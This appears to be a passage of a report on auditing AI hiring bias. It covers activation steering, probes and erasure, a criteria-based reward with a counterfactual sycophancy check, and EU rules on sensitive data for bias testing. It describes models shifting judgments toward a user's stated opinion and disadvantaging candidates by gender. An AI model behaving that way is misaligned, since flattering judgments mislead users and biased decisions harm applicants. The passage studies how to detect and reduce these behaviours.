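Fuentes and Mueller also showed that the direction can affect hiring. Pushing activations toward "beginner" cut the share of candidates hired from 50% to 25% in Gemma-2-2B and from 95% to 41% in Llama-3-8B. But a strong push can have effects that the small natural differences between groups do not. In Llama, the rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than the accepted ones, so the score evidently didn't cause those rejections. If changing the name leaves every hiring decision the same,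 the model isn't relying on the name in that test, even if its activations change. An internal difference is still a good reason to test more prompts, since Karvonen and Marks's models looked fair until the prompt described a real company.

When a developer says a cue has been erased, the auditor has to show that it is absent. A probe that fails to detect gender may be too simple or applied to the wrong layer. The test set may also be too small. With 200 examples and a guessing rate of 50%, a probe's score varies by about 3.5 points by chance, so a score of 53% could mean no leakage or quite a lot. Developers who choose the probe themselves can also stop at one that fails, without any dishonesty. A probe that does detect gender isn't conclusive either, because its predictions may be based on job content, and the model may not use the information the probe detects.

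A fall in accuracy after erasure is just as ambiguous, because erasure can also remove other information the model needs. When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase BERT's confirmed shortcuts, accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell by about 15 points. A retraining method aimed at the same shortcuts lowered accuracy on that test by at most 1.2 points, and raised it by 12.6 points on another test designed to catch models that rely on shared words. Unless the retraining left most of the reliance in place, most of the 15-point drop must have come from damage to other information. Changing the cue in the text and checking whether the answer changes gives more direct evidence of use than a probe or a drop in accuracy.

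### Building the comparison into training

Developers can also make the comparison part of the reward that trains a model. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. With Claude's help, they turned it into 329 separate criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is

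reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

where each weight w sets how much a criterion counts. An outsider can read the criteria and the weights, which is impossible with an ordinary reward model that produces only a total.

Under the first version of the sycophancy criterion, the grader looked for signs such as praise. But praise can be deserved, as when a poem is good, so Gaebler and colleagues replaced this check with a comparison. The grader now requests a new answer to a neutral version of the prompt, which omits the user's stated opinion but keeps everything relevant to the task. It then scores whether the model's judgment changed. The discrimination criterion works the same way, with demographic information removed. Both criteria therefore state what the grader may remove and use the answer given without that information as the standard.

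Gaebler and colleagues estimated the weights from rankings that the models made with the constitution as a guide. Because the weights were visible, they revealed a mistake for Gemma 3 12B, where the weight on sycophancy was positive and the reward therefore encouraged something the constitution discourages. Changing that weight to a penalty made the trained model's ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user said they liked it. The improvement carried over from poems and mathematics to written arguments, though the user's stated opinion still had some effect.

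In another experiment, they deliberately biased the preference labels toward gender stereotypes about jobs. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the models trained with them, and it spread to film recommendations. The reward built from criteria passed on much less, because its discrimination criterion records whether gender changed the answer but not which gender benefited. No weight on that criterion can specifically reward stereotypes, although weights on other criteria that correlate with stereotypes still could.

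This method depends on the neutral version leaving out the forbidden cue. If the grader leaves "she" in the prompt, as Christian and Mazor's models often did, the comparison may not reveal a problem. In these experiments, the model being trained also graded itself, so it could make the same mistake in both roles. Gaebler and colleagues published the prompts, answers, grades and weights, so others can look for such failures. They also warn that the criteria give no direct control over behavior they leave out.

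### Whose group membership may an auditor record?

An auditor can test invented applicants called Peter and Petra without knowing anything about real people. To find out whether a model disadvantages real women through some unnoticed proxy, the auditor needs to know which applicants are women. Guessing from names is possible but blurs the result. Suppose two groups are equally large and the auditor assigns 80% of each correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the model's decisions. Each assigned group is then one-fifth people from the other, and the measured gap is

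(0.8 − 0.2) × true gap

so a real difference of 10 points looks like 6.

In the European Union, recording the information can conflict with privacy law. Race, religion and health, but not sex or age, are "special categories" of personal data, which organizations may process only under limited exceptions. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) discusses Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, the first attempt to allow for bias testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026, and a new Article 4a now covers the use of such data for bias testing.

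The first paragraph of *Art. 4a AI Act*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally" process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that this cannot be done effectively with other data, including synthetic data. This probably means that a provider should test with invented applicants where that is enough, and use data on real people's race only for questions such as whether an unnoticed proxy affects outcomes. The permission is for providers, so it does not by itself entitle a journalist or a rejected applicant's lawyer to collect the same data.

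The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will not apply until December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Until then, what outsiders can check depends largely on what companies choose to disclose.

Even the organization using a system may know little about it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an independent audit of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses software from another company, TalentClue, to find and shortlist candidates. The audit covered seven stages, including decisions by the agency's staff and by employers, and found pronounced inequalities by age, gender identity and salary level. Barcelona Activa lacked key information about how TalentClue matches candidates to jobs and evaluates the matching.
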